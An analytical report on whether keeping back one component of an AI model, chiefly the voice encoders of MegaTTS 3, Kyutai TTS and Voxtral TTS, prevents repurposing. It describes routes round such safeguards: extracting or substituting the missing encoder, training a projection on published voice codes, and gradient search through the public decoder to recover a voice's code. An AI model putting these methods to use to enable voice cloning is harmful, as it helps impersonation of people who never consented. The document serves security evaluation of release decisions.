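# Whether withholding a model's internal component from public release protects against repurposing attacks

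## What is withheld, what stays visible, and what an attacker wants

A developer can publish a trained AI model, so that anyone can copy, study and change it, or keep the model on its own servers and answer requests. Some developers do something in between, publishing most of the model or serving its outputs but holding back one part, hoping to prevent outsiders from using the model in certain ways. For example, a developer might release a speech model without the encoder that would let users clone any voice from a recording. The withheld component is the part the developer keeps back, and the released part is everything about the model that outsiders can download or run.

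How well withholding a component protects a model depends on what an attacker can learn about the component from the released part, and on how much of the component the attacker needs.

### A network as a chain of parts

A neural network is a calculation that runs in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that turns every negative number into zero) and passes the resulting list on. The multipliers are the network's parameters, also called weights. Training sets them by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. The list that passes from one layer to the next is the hidden state, and its length is the hidden dimension, written h.

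Layers group into larger parts with distinct jobs. In many speech and image systems an encoder turns a recording or a picture into a compact code, and a decoder turns the code back. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniReFP*, describe most vision models as a "backbone", which holds most of the parameters and most of the visual knowledge, followed by a light "head" that turns the backbone's result into a label or an outline. In a language model the last part is the output layer, a matrix W. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole model in one line:

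probabilities = softmax(W · g(prompt))

Here g is all the layers before the last, and g(prompt) is the final hidden state. W has h columns and one row for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(prompt) gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In practice the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension h. The LLaMA language models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

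In a toy example, the prompt is "The capital of France is", the vocabulary has three words, and the final hidden state is (2, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (1, −2) for "cheese". The logit for "Paris" is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. The logits for "Rome" and "cheese" are 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total. The model therefore gives "Paris" a probability of 84.4%, "Rome" 11.4% and "cheese" 4.2%.

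Suppose someone halves the first column of W and adjusts the earlier layers so that the first number in the hidden state doubles. The hidden state becomes (4, 1), the row for "Paris" becomes (0.5, 1), and its logit is still 3. The other logits also stay the same. A change to the parameters that leaves the network's behaviour the same is called a symmetry. Querying cannot detect a symmetry, so an outsider who sees only outputs can at best recover a network's parameters up to its symmetries.

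### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an outsider gets only the model's answers, such as a label or a piece of text. The developer runs the model and can limit requests or close an account.

At the next level, the service returns logits with its answers. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) use a finer scale, from the top label alone, through confidence scores for some or all labels, to raw logits, and they expect attacks to become more effective at each step. The toy model shows why. A bare answer is one word, while the logits behind it are three precise numbers, and with LLaMA's vocabulary there would be 32,000. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service in 2024 that returned the full list. Several did return scores for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores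 of chosen tokens, which was enough to rebuild the list piece by piece and then, up to a symmetry, the output layer. A service's level therefore depends on what an outsider can work out from its answers as well as on what it returns directly.

Access changes again when outsiders can download all of a model's weights except one part. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) calls this a "partially protected open-weight" release. Outsiders can run the released part on private hardware, read its hidden states and retrain its parameters on any data. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input or parameter changed slightly. The developer sees none of this and cannot revoke the access.

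Lastly, a developer can publish every weight and withhold only a secret key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the parameters. The rearranged model has abilities that the public version lacks.

The usual categories of openness don't fit the two partial releases well. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current language models by whether their weights, training data and training pipeline are public, and treats weights as either open or closed. A model with one part missing is open for most research purposes but, if the withholding works, closed for one particular use.

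### What counts as a repurposing attack

A repurposing attack makes a released or served model do something its developer meant to prevent. For fully open models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) for a harmful application, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, and undoing earlier safety training. Withholding a component is supposed to prevent certain uses even when an attacker tries all of these methods, because the model lacks a part those uses require.

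"Repurposing attack" is not a settled term. Geng and colleagues use "cross-task model repurposing attack" for something narrower, in which a thief takes a stolen vision model, keeps the backbone and attaches a new head for a different task, thereby escaping the tests that would prove ownership. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021), the attacker slips doctored examples into a model's training data so that it secretly performs a second task. *SnatchML* (2024) describes an attack that does not require tampering with training, and considers attackers who see either a deployed model's logits or its internal states. In all three works, the attacker uses a model for a purpose its developer did not intend, but the attacker's level of access differs.

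The nearest established category is "model diversion", from the taxonomy that Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew up from press reports in *Generative AI Misuse*. It means repurposing a pre-trained model so that it departs from its intended function or from the uses its developers envisaged. Their examples are DarkBERT, which researchers made by training the open language model BERT on text from the dark web, and FreedomGPT, an uncensored chatbot. The taxonomy lists jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) and model extraction separately, but extraction and diversion are harder to separate when a model has a missing part, since an attacker may extract that part in order to divert the model. Only two of the 191 cases in the dataset, which covers January 2023 to March 2024, were counted as model diversion. This is weak evidence that diversion is rare, because the press mostly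 reports misuse that somebody notices, and Marchal and colleagues warn that attacks on models may go unreported.

### Four routes past a missing part

The most direct attack on a withheld component is extraction, which means recovering its parameters, exactly or up to a symmetry. The attacker treats the observed outputs as equations and tries to solve them for the hidden parameters.

Substitution is less demanding than recovering the withheld component, because the attacker only has to build a different component that does the same job well enough. The released part helps greatly, since the attacker can use it to test each attempt. For example, a released decoder accepts codes of a particular form, and any encoder will work if the decoder turns its codes into the right sound or picture, whatever the encoder's parameters are.

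A third possibility is to search for the input that the missing component would have supplied, without replacing the component itself. The attacker guesses at this input, runs the released part, measures how far the result is from the one wanted, and uses gradients to improve the guess. This yields only one usable input at a time, so the attacker must repeat the search for every new use. A related technique also works on hosted models. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) made four image classifiers sort text by sentiment and topic, and also classify DNA sequences, by changing how the inputs were presented and leaving the classifiers' parameters untouched.

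Distillation trains a new model or component to imitate another by learning from its outputs. An attacker can use it to make a substitute for the withheld component, if a public service still runs the complete model, or to replace the whole model, so that the missing component no longer matters. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image protection, excludes distillation on the ground that no defence built into a model's weights can in principle withstand it. However, distillation requires outputs that the attacker can obtain and that exhibit the desired capability, so it cannot reproduce a component whose work never appears in any public output.

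Research on defences often tests only some of these routes. *Gradient Immunity* lets its attacker retrain all the exposed weights but rules out deleting, bypassing, replacing or independently retraining the protected component, on the grounds that those attacks take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may well be true in a given case, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a component needs to know what resources an attacker would need to replace it. A defence that works under this restriction has not been shown to work against the excluded attacks.

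### Doing the job or copying the original

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing. Accuracy means getting the right answers on the task, while fidelity means giving the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. In their account, a thief who wants a working model needs accuracy, and someone doing reconnaissance, such as searching for inputs that will fool the original, needs fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is a copy that matches the original on every possible input. Accuracy is the easiest goal in their taxonomy because the copy need not reproduce the original's errors.

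In their experiments, fidelity was much harder to achieve than accuracy. One target classified house-number digits with 97.36% accuracy. An attacker given the target's labels for just 250 images trained a copy that reached 95.82%, and with 4,000 labels the copy was 0.29 percentage points less accurate than the target. This generously assumes that the attacker also had the target's training images, without their labels. To test fidelity, the researchers trained copies of a model that classified small pictures of clothing, using the target's own answers, the same random starting values and the same order of examples. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs.

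A repurposing attacker nearly always wants accuracy. Somebody who wants to clone voices needs an encoder that produces good clones, but it doesn't have to be the developer's. A proof that nobody can recover the hidden parameters therefore doesn't rule out repurposing. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) first defines security as the inability to recover the original weights, then notes that this does not stop practical attacks that never need full recovery, and goes on to stronger definitions. One of them compares the computation needed to run the released version with that needed to run the original.

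### Secrecy as a foundation and secrecy as a hurdle

Security engineers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether hiding part of a system protects it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher must remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enemy may capture a machine or bribe a clerk, and a short key is easier to change afterwards than a whole design. Cryptographers criticise the opposite practice, relying on opponents not knowing how a system works, as "security through obscurity".

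A withheld component resembles a secret design more than a key. It is large, the rest of the model partly reflects its structure, and the developer cannot replace it for copies of the released part that people have already downloaded.

Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who advises designers to assume that opponents know the system in detail but still sees nothing wrong with keeping it secret as an extra obstacle. His example is the German Enigma cipher machine. British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, a detail that was not part of the key.

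In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security engineer Ross Anderson put the debate in mathematical form. He starts from a standard model of software testing, in which the rate of failures after t hours of testing and repair is about K/t, where K reflects the initial quality of the code. Suppose the vendor hides the source code and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If testers work under the same handicap, they get only t/λ hours' worth of results and leave more flaws behind, which an attacker with a full view would find at a rate of λK/t. But hiding the code also slows the attacker by a factor of λ, so the rate is K/t again, the same as if the code had been open.

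The result holds only if there are many independent flaws, found at random and fixed as soon as they are discovered. Anderson examines what happens when these conditions fail. One exception favours secrecy for a while, because attackers take longer to check whether a newly published type of attack works on a closed system. Another exception shows how such a delay can end. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had a fairly obscure design, and for some 20 years no attacks on them were published because few outsiders looked at them. The first published attacks, in late 2000, led to many more, which left the technology largely ineffective.

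The condition about repair is far from met for AI models. Zingg and colleagues point out that no cheap and robust way exists to patch a language model, that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a fix. Openness therefore gives attackers its full benefit but defenders only part of it, which is an argument for withholding something. The same facts also weaken the case for withholding, because once somebody rebuilds the missing component, the developer can do nothing about the copies in circulation. The remaining argument for withholding is that it delays attacks or makes them harder. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) similarly argues that the attacks it surveys all remain possible to some extent without full access to the model, but become harder.

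### Measuring the cost

If withholding buys cost, the natural measure is the attacker's bill. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set a demanding target for a related defence, which trains a model to resist harmful adaptation. They want to raise the expense, in data and in computing, until an adversary "would rather start from scratch". Applied to a missing part, this suggests comparing three costs for the same capability at the same quality: with the part in hand, with the part missing, and from scratch. The protection can then be written as a fraction:

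(cost with part missing − cost with part in hand) / (cost from scratch − cost with part in hand)

A value of 0 means that withholding the component achieved nothing, and a value of 1 means that the released part no longer saves the attacker anything. In an invented example, an attack costs $100 with the withheld component, $5,000 without it and $1 million from scratch. Withholding the component makes the attack 50 times as expensive, which may deter a casual abuser. But the increase is only about half of one percent of the gap between $100 and the cost of starting from scratch, and it would hardly hinder a determined group.

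An attacker starting "from scratch" can still use whatever else is available. As Henderson and colleagues observe of access controls in general, that includes an equally capable open model if one exists. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models such alternatives for whole AI systems and argues that withholding delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability. Each route (theft, distillation, a rival's release and so on) delivers a substitute at some average rate, and the rates add up. With illustrative rates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 a year, the expected wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. Closing the slowest route raises the wait to 1.25 years, and closing the fastest raises it to 2.2. The same withheld component may therefore be worth a great deal or very little, depending on what else is available.

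Commey also assumes that different actors find their substitutes independently, which overstates how much protection withholding provides. The first person to build a replacement encoder may spend months on it, but the result is a file. If that person posts it online, everyone else needs roughly the same effort as if the original encoder had been released.

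## Speech models released without their voice encoder: MegaTTS 3 and Kyutai TTS

Older text-to-speech programs speak in a fixed set of voices. Many newer ones can copy a voice that wasn't in their training data from a few seconds of audio, which is called voice cloning or, among engineers, zero-shot synthesis. Voice cloning is useful for audiobooks and voice assistants, but fraudsters also use it to impersonate people's relatives over the phone. In 2025, ByteDance and Kyutai published such models but withheld the voice encoder, the component that lets a model take in new voices.

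### How a recording becomes a voice

To copy a voice, a voice-cloning model needs a description of it, which an encoder makes from a short reference recording. Some encoders keep only the general character of the voice. The one in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), for example, extracts timbre (the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch) and does not need a transcript of the recording. Other encoders produce a much more detailed code, from which a decoder can rebuild the recording almost perfectly.

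MegaTTS 3 has the fuller kind of encoder. *MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system with two main parts. The first, WaveVAE, is an encoder E and a decoder D trained together to make D(E(s)) as close as possible to the original speech s. In the paper's experiments, the encoder reduces one second of speech from 16,000 numbers to 25 lists of 32 numbers, or 800 in all.

The second part is the generator, which produces new codes. During training, it receives the code of a real utterance with a stretch blanked out, and the speech sounds of the whole utterance, and has to fill in the blank. The speech sounds give it only an average pronunciation, so it learns to take the speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm from the visible stretch of code. To clone a voice, a user supplies the code of a reference recording as the visible stretch and new text for the blank. The generator fills in the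 code for the new text, and the decoder turns it into sound.

The generator therefore receives information about a voice only through that voice's code. Someone who has the generator and decoder but not the encoder cannot feed in a recording of a neighbour, however good it is. They can still make any voice whose code is already public say anything.

### What ByteDance and Kyutai kept back

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS 3 on 22 March 2025, according to the project's readme file, *MegaTTS 3* (2025). On the model's web page, ByteDance said it had not uploaded the WaveVAE encoder's parameters "for security issues". Users got a set of recordings with their codes already computed. Anyone who wanted another voice could submit a clip of up to 24 seconds to a queue, and ByteDance would publish its code after checking that the voice raised no safety problem. The company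 described the project as mainly academic and promised codes for some common speech benchmarks. ByteDance did publish voices from the queue. A tutorial by the user kjasdk lists three batches of user submissions, along with official examples and clips from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection.

In May 2025 Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, promised in *Unmute* to give access to its voice-cloning model "in a controlled way". When it released Kyutai TTS on 3 July, it also withheld the cloning ability "to prevent abuse" and supplied hundreds of ready-made voices. Its stated aim was that people's voices should be cloned only with their consent. The withheld encoder, which Kyutai calls the voice embedding model, takes a 10-second voice sample. According to Kyutai, the generated speech matches the sample's intonation, mannerisms and recording quality as well as its timbre.

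Kyutai also explained why it withheld the voice encoder instead of relying on a watermark, an inaudible signal that marks audio as synthetic. Users of an open model can switch the watermark off. In Kyutai's early experiments, passing audio through Mimi, its own public audio encoder and decoder, also removed every watermark used in existing speech systems.

People who wanted more voices could donate their own. The project ran from June 2025 to February 2026, and 228 of 374 submissions passed Kyutai's verification. Donors agreed to *Terms of Use* that let Kyutai publish both the recording and its code for anyone to use, subject to an acceptable-use policy.

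Some users objected to these restrictions. In spring 2025, the user twpc asked ByteDance to release the encoder, arguing that outsiders could help find vulnerabilities in it and that its absence limited what they could use, study and contribute. The first argument is weak because ByteDance was worried about people misusing a working encoder, which inspecting it would not prevent. The second is stronger, because a researcher who wanted to test MegaTTS 3 on unusual accents or noisy recordings had to send every clip to ByteDance and wait.

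### What a published pair gives away

The developers released each ready-made voice as a recording paired with the code that the withheld encoder had computed from it. Training an encoder requires such pairs, with the recording as the input and the code as the correct output. In most model-stealing research, the attacker has to collect the outputs by querying a service. Here the developers published the codes because the voices would not work without them.

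Each pair of a recording and its code also holds far more information than the single label an image classifier returns. A 24-second clip for MegaTTS 3 comes with 600 lists of 32 numbers, or 19,200 numbers in all, and a 10-second sample for Kyutai TTS comes with a 512-by-125 code, or 64,000 numbers. Numbers from one recording resemble each other, and a few hundred speakers cover a small part of the variety in human voices. But ByteDance's queue and Kyutai's donation project, which were meant to make the restriction bearable for honest users, both kept adding pairs.

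A related public encoder reduces the work further, because a model trained from scratch must first learn which features of a sound wave matter, and the public encoder already extracts them. As a simplified example, suppose a public encoder turns each recording into two numbers, x and y, and the withheld encoder's code is a single number equal to ax + by, with a and b unknown. One published recording has x = 1, y = 2 and a code of 4, and another has x = 3, y = 1 and a code of 7. So a + 2b = 4 and 3a + b = 7, which gives a = 2 and b = 1, and anyone can then compute the code of any recording. Real codes are long and the relation between two encoders is rarely so simple, so the attacker needs many more pairs of recordings and codes and gets only an approximation, though that may be enough for cloning.

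Both systems had related models that were already public. Kyutai had published Mimi. ByteDance stated that it had based WaveVAE mainly on WavTokenizer, a public speech encoder and decoder, and Jiang and colleagues published the length of the encoded representation and many of the training settings. The files for ByteDance's online demonstration included a code folder named "encoder" beside the decoder's, but not the encoder's trained parameters. WavTokenizer showed outsiders what sort of network to build, but it could not directly replace the missing encoder because it produces 75 discrete symbols a second, while WaveVAE produces 25 lists of continuous numbers.

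MegaTTS 3 users also had the decoder. A copy of the release that the user mrfakename made in spring 2025 contains the decoder's parameters and no encoder. It lets an attacker test a candidate encoder on any speech at all, paired or not, with the same comparison that WaveVAE's own training relied on. The test leaves one gap, because a code may decode into the right sound and still look unfamiliar to the generator, which has only ever met codes from the original encoder. The published pairs help to close the gap by showing what familiar codes look like. (An attacker who wants just one voice can also skip the encoder and search for that voice's code, the approach at issue with a later model, Voxtral TTS.)

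A more expensive method is to retrain the generator with a public encoder in place of the withheld one, WaveVAE, and this would still produce a fair voice cloner. To measure WaveVAE's contribution, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two public alternatives, DAC and EnCodec, and retrained the generator on their codes. Speaker similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.71 to 0.64 with DAC and to 0.56 with EnCodec. Retraining took the researchers a million steps on eight A100 graphics processors.

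### The two replacements

An unofficial encoder for MegaTTS 3 was circulating by about July 2025, roughly four months after the release, and may have appeared earlier. The date comes from the age of the files in the user sani2024's copy of a public demonstration, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, where visitors uploaded a recording and typed text for the cloned voice to speak. The demonstration's makers credited the encoder to a pseudonymous user. They called the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution" but thought it worked well for some purposes. Nobody seems to have measured how its clones compare with those made using ByteDance's own encoder.

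It is also unclear where this encoder came from. The user may have trained it on the published pairs, trained it against the released decoder, or obtained ByteDance's original parameters from somebody who had them. The demonstration's makers thank the user but do not explain how the user got it. This matters for judging the defence. If the user trained the encoder, one outsider rebuilt the missing part within four months from what ByteDance had published. If the parameters leaked, the episode shows only that a company can fail to keep them private, and the difficulty of building a substitute remains unknown. Either way, the restriction stopped working for anyone who found the encoder.

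The origin of the Kyutai encoder replica is much better documented. The developer jspaulsen built a substitute for the encoder without trying to extract the original. jspaulsen froze Mimi's encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and added a small trainable network, called a projection, to convert Mimi's output into Kyutai's voice code. The developer trained the projection on the codes that Kyutai had published with its voices. The replica turns 10 seconds of audio into a 512-by-125 code, the form that Kyutai TTS expects.

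The published version was saved after only 500 training steps. That was about 83 passes through the data, or six steps per pass, which suggests a small collection of voices. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues needed two million steps to train WaveVAE's encoder and decoder from scratch. Steps vary in size and the tasks differ, so the ratio gives only a rough idea of how much work a frozen public encoder saves.

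It is unclear how well the replica clones voices. The developer reported only a best value of 0.179 on an unnamed metric, probably the training error (zero would mean identical codes), and gave no listening test or similarity score for the resulting speech. After 83 passes over a small dataset, the projection may have memorised the published voices and do badly on new ones, which are the only voices a cloner needs it for. Kyutai also cleaned the original recordings with an internal program before computing their codes, so a replica trained on the uncleaned versions has to learn the effect of the cleaning too. The replica was online by February 2026, at most about seven months after the release of Kyutai TTS.

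### Kokoro and MiniMax-Music3

These two successes may overstate how often attempts to replace a missing encoder work, because people who give up seldom announce it. At least two other audio models came out without an encoder.

Kokoro-82M is a small open text-to-speech model. In early 2025, the user cgarijo-Ci21 asked on its discussion page where the closed encoder was, after failing to find it in the description or published code. MiniMax-Music3, which generates music, prompted a similar question. The user arifqai noted that MiniMax had released the decoder for the model's discrete music symbols but not the encoder that produces them. Someone replied that the official files included the encoder, then corrected this to say that they contained only a different encoder, for the continuous waveform. SimpleTuner's *MiniMax Music 3 Audio VAE*, published in August 2026, is a converted copy of the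 waveform encoder, and its makers state that it is not the missing one.

Neither discussion mentions a replacement for the withheld part. This is only weak evidence that nobody has bypassed the restriction, since someone may have built a substitute and kept it private or posted it elsewhere. Even if no replacement exists, it is hard to say whether that is because building one is difficult or because few people want one. A person who wants to clone a voice has little reason to rebuild Kokoro's encoder when other models can do it without modification.

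### What the delay was worth

Such models already existed when ByteDance released MegaTTS 3. Jiang and colleagues compared their system with several of them, including CosyVoice, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. They ran CosyVoice and F5-TTS from the official code and published parameters. MaskGCT's developers at Amphion had published the components that turn a recording into codes. Jiang and colleagues used a separate speaker-recognition network to score how similar the generated speech was to the reference recording, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also asked listeners to rate the resemblance from 1 to 5, and used a speech recogniser to count mispronounced words.

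| System | Similarity score | Listeners' rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 | 0.71 | 3.98 | 1.82% |
| MaskGCT | 0.69 | not reported | 2.63% |
| F5-TTS | 0.66 | 3.96 | 1.96% |
| CosyVoice | 0.62 | 3.93 | 2.24% |
| Real recordings of the same speakers | 0.68 | 3.92 | 1.94% |

The developers ran these tests themselves, on read English, and took MaskGCT's figures from its paper. Even so, MegaTTS 3 led only narrowly. Listeners rated it and F5-TTS almost equally for resemblance to the speaker, and rated both above real recordings of that speaker. Commey's argument that withholding delays only people who lack another route fully applies here, because a fraudster who needed an English voice in March 2025 could use F5-TTS without needing WaveVAE.

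Kyutai's results are more mixed. In its own tests on 15 English news articles, its model scored 77.1% for voice similarity, while CSM, an open competitor, scored 82.5%. CSM made nearly twice as many word errors (5.47% against 2.82%), but on resemblance alone, it already offered the public more than Kyutai was withholding. In French, Kyutai TTS scored 78.7%, compared with 63.8% for the best competitor tested, a commercial service from ElevenLabs, and 61.1% for the open model Dia. Fifteen articles per language is a small sample, but the results suggest that Kyutai's restriction had more to protect in French than in English.

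Kyutai made the same kind of comparison for a smaller English model, which it trained on public data. That model can clone a voice without the withheld encoder. The user places a recording, encoded by Mimi, at the start of the output, and the model continues in the same voice. Kyutai reported a similarity of 74.9% for this model, against 80.9% for the main model on the same test, and concluded that releasing it seemed safe because existing models such as CSM did about as well. This standard is reasonable, but a developer who applies it will release more each year, since the best open model keeps improving. Based on the figures in its own news-article comparison, Kyutai could have justified releasing the main model's encoder for English by the same standard.

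On 13 January 2026, a little over six months after releasing Kyutai TTS, Kyutai published *Pocket TTS*, a model that includes voice cloning. It has only 100 million parameters, runs on an ordinary laptop processor and copies a voice from a plain audio file. Kyutai now restricts cloning through its terms. Users must share their contact details and accept conditions that forbid cloning anyone without explicit and lawful consent, and a separate version without cloning is available to those who don't. However, the licence allows redistribution, and a third party, OpenEnsemble, has republished the English cloning parameters without the sign-up step, though it repeats the conditions. Kyutai still invites voice donations for the older, larger model.

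The same month, the Chinese developer Qwen released Qwen3-TTS, which clones a voice from three seconds of audio, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The programmer Simon Willison tried it on a recording of himself and wrote in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* that voice cloning was now available to anyone with a graphics processor and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser.

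ByteDance's restriction mostly delayed people who wanted MegaTTS 3 in particular, many of whom were probably researchers and hobbyists. Kyutai's restriction may have given somewhat more protection, at least to French speakers, whose voices were harder to copy well with the open models in its test. It is uncertain how long that protection lasted, but Kyutai extended Pocket TTS to French in spring 2026.

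## Voxtral TTS: searching for the code when the encoder is missing

A replacement encoder can turn any recording into a code, but someone who wants to copy one voice needs only that voice's code. In 2026 the Paris company Mistral released a text-to-speech model, Voxtral TTS, with its decoder but without its encoder. A published account soon described how to search for a voice's code directly.

### What Mistral released

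Mistral released Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) reported that day. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists three components. A backbone with 3.4 billion parameters takes a voice sample and text and generates an outline of the speech, moment by moment. An acoustic model with 390 million parameters fills in the fine detail. A codec with 300 million parameters consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. These two halves mirror each other, so the encoder probably has about 150 million parameters, less than 4% of the system.

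The public files lack that encoder. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, warns that supplying a voice recording therefore produces an error. Users of the public version can choose among 20 preset voices. Voice cloning remained available on Mistral's platform, where the company at launch charged $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text.

The missing encoder was easy to overlook. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that Mistral was releasing the full weights. The technical paper, *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026), also announced the release of the weights without mentioning the omission. Users noticed when they tried the model. *Preset dutch voices*, a page on the model's Hugging Face discussion board, lists threads in which users asked whether voice cloning was broken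 and why the model was not open source.

### Safety, revenue or both

Neither Mistral's launch announcement nor the official model description, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, explains why the company left out the encoder. The description refers users to Mistral's platform for custom voices and tells them to obey the law and avoid misuse.

Mistral came closest to explaining why it withheld the encoder shortly after the release, when an audience member at a conference asked Mistral scientist Samuel Humeau whether the encoder was open. Humeau (2026), in *Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs*, replied that Mistral "just didn't want to give everybody the ability to clone any voice" and offered cloning only "in a proprietary fashion for now". ByteDance and Kyutai had cited security and abuse as their reasons, but Humeau did not say why Mistral wanted to limit cloning and mentioned neither fraud nor revenue.

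His answer is compatible with a safety motive, because Mistral controls who can clone voices only while it runs the encoder itself. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told VentureBeat that the company was happy to give businesses its weights and then sees none of their data. He did not say whether those weights included the encoder.

The answer fits a commercial motive equally well. Stock also said that people adopt and build on software that is open source and cheap, and Mistral earns money from paid services around its open models, including voice cloning. On its speech products page, Mistral offers to "replicate any voice from a sample as short as 3 seconds".

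The licence doesn't settle the matter. According to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), the licence for earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use, but the one for Voxtral TTS did not. Mistral attributes the change to the recordings behind the preset voices, which have their own non-commercial licence.

How to judge the restriction depends on Mistral's motive. If Mistral wanted to protect its revenue, withholding the encoder has to keep businesses from leaving the paid service, and a slow, rough workaround that they have no licence to use commercially is little threat. But the same workaround could defeat the restriction if the aim was to prevent impersonation, because an impersonator would ignore the licence and may need only one voice, copied just well enough for a phone call.

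### What a Voxtral code contains

MegaTTS 3 represents speech with continuous numbers, which can take any value, while Voxtral's codec uses discrete codes, in which every number comes from a fixed list. The codec cuts a recording into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 a second, and turns each frame into 37 of these numbers, called tokens.

One of the 37 tokens is semantic and selects an entry from a learned list of 8,192. Liu and colleagues trained it to carry the linguistic content of the speech by matching it to the hidden states of Whisper, a public speech recogniser. The other 36 are acoustic and hold the remaining detail of the sound. Each acoustic token takes one of 21 evenly spaced levels.

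A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one entry from 8,192 takes 13 bits, because 8,192 is 2 multiplied by itself 13 times. Choosing one level from 21 takes about 4.39 bits. Therefore:

bits per frame = log₂(8,192) + 36 × log₂(21) ≈ 13 + 158.1 = 171.1

bits per second = 12.5 × 171.1 ≈ 2,139

The code uses about 2.1 kilobits a second. Humeau estimates that a standard MP3 file uses about 200 kilobits a second and the words alone of his own talk barely 15 bits a second. The code is therefore about a hundredth the size of the MP3, but it holds over 140 times as much information as a transcript, and the extra information includes the speaker's voice.

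Mistral made the code compact so that the backbone would have less to generate, which also leaves an attacker less to find. Three seconds of speech, the minimum for cloning according to Liu and colleagues, take up about 800 bytes, roughly the size of a paragraph of plain text. Eight seconds take up 100 frames, or 3,700 tokens.

### Using the decoder to check guesses

The search runs each guess at the code through the public decoder and compares the result with the target recording. It needs neither an encoder nor the published pairs that the replica of Kyutai's encoder depended on.

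Random guessing would almost certainly fail, since the number of possible codes for a single frame has 52 digits. But outsiders can run the decoder, so they can use gradients to find which way to adjust each number in the code.

In a toy example, a decoder turns a single number c into a sound with a loudness of 10c + 2, and the recording has a loudness of 8. A first guess of c = 0.2 gives a loudness of 4, which is 4 too low. The gradient is 10, so raising c by 0.4, to 0.6, adds the missing 4. In a real decoder, thousands of numbers interact and the gradients change as the code changes, so the search takes many small steps and may stop at a code that is good but not the best.

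Discrete codes make this harder. Suppose c can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the system rounds any other value to the nearest of these. Moving c from 0.20 to 0.21 changes nothing, because 0.21 rounds back to 0.2. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to move c. An attacker could round only at the end of the search, but rounding thousands of numbers at once may introduce enough small errors to spoil the match. The attacker can't skip rounding altogether, because the backbone takes only tokens as input.

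The semantic token is even harder to find because neighbouring entries in its list, such as 4,000 and 4,001, need not resemble each other, while neighbouring levels of an acoustic token represent similar values.

Engineers face the same problem when they train networks that contain rounding steps. Their standard approximation is to round the numbers when computing the output but calculate the gradients as if no rounding had happened. These gradients are slightly wrong but often good enough, and an attacker can use the same method.

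The codec's training probably also helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues rounded the acoustic numbers in only half of the training samples, added random noise to them in a quarter, and left them unrounded in the rest. The decoder therefore learned to produce sensible speech from codes that are slightly off, so a search doesn't have to find the exact code that Mistral's encoder would have produced.

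### An hour for eight seconds

daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* summarises a 2026 article on the website Towards Data Science that describes such a search on Voxtral. The search recovered codes from a target recording, which made approximate voice cloning possible. It took about an hour for 8 seconds of audio on an Apple M-series chip, the kind found in Apple's laptops. The article also reports that the decoder tolerates changes to the code, as its training would suggest, and that the semantic tokens do not encode the meaning of words, despite their name.

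The summary gives no similarity score, listening test or number of voices tried, so it is hard to know how good "approximate" is. Liu and colleagues tested Voxtral's cloning with the encoder in place. Native speakers of nine languages preferred its clones to those of a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, in 68.4% of comparisons, ranging from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. These figures measure the quality of the cloning Mistral withheld, but a clone made from a code found by search could be much worse.

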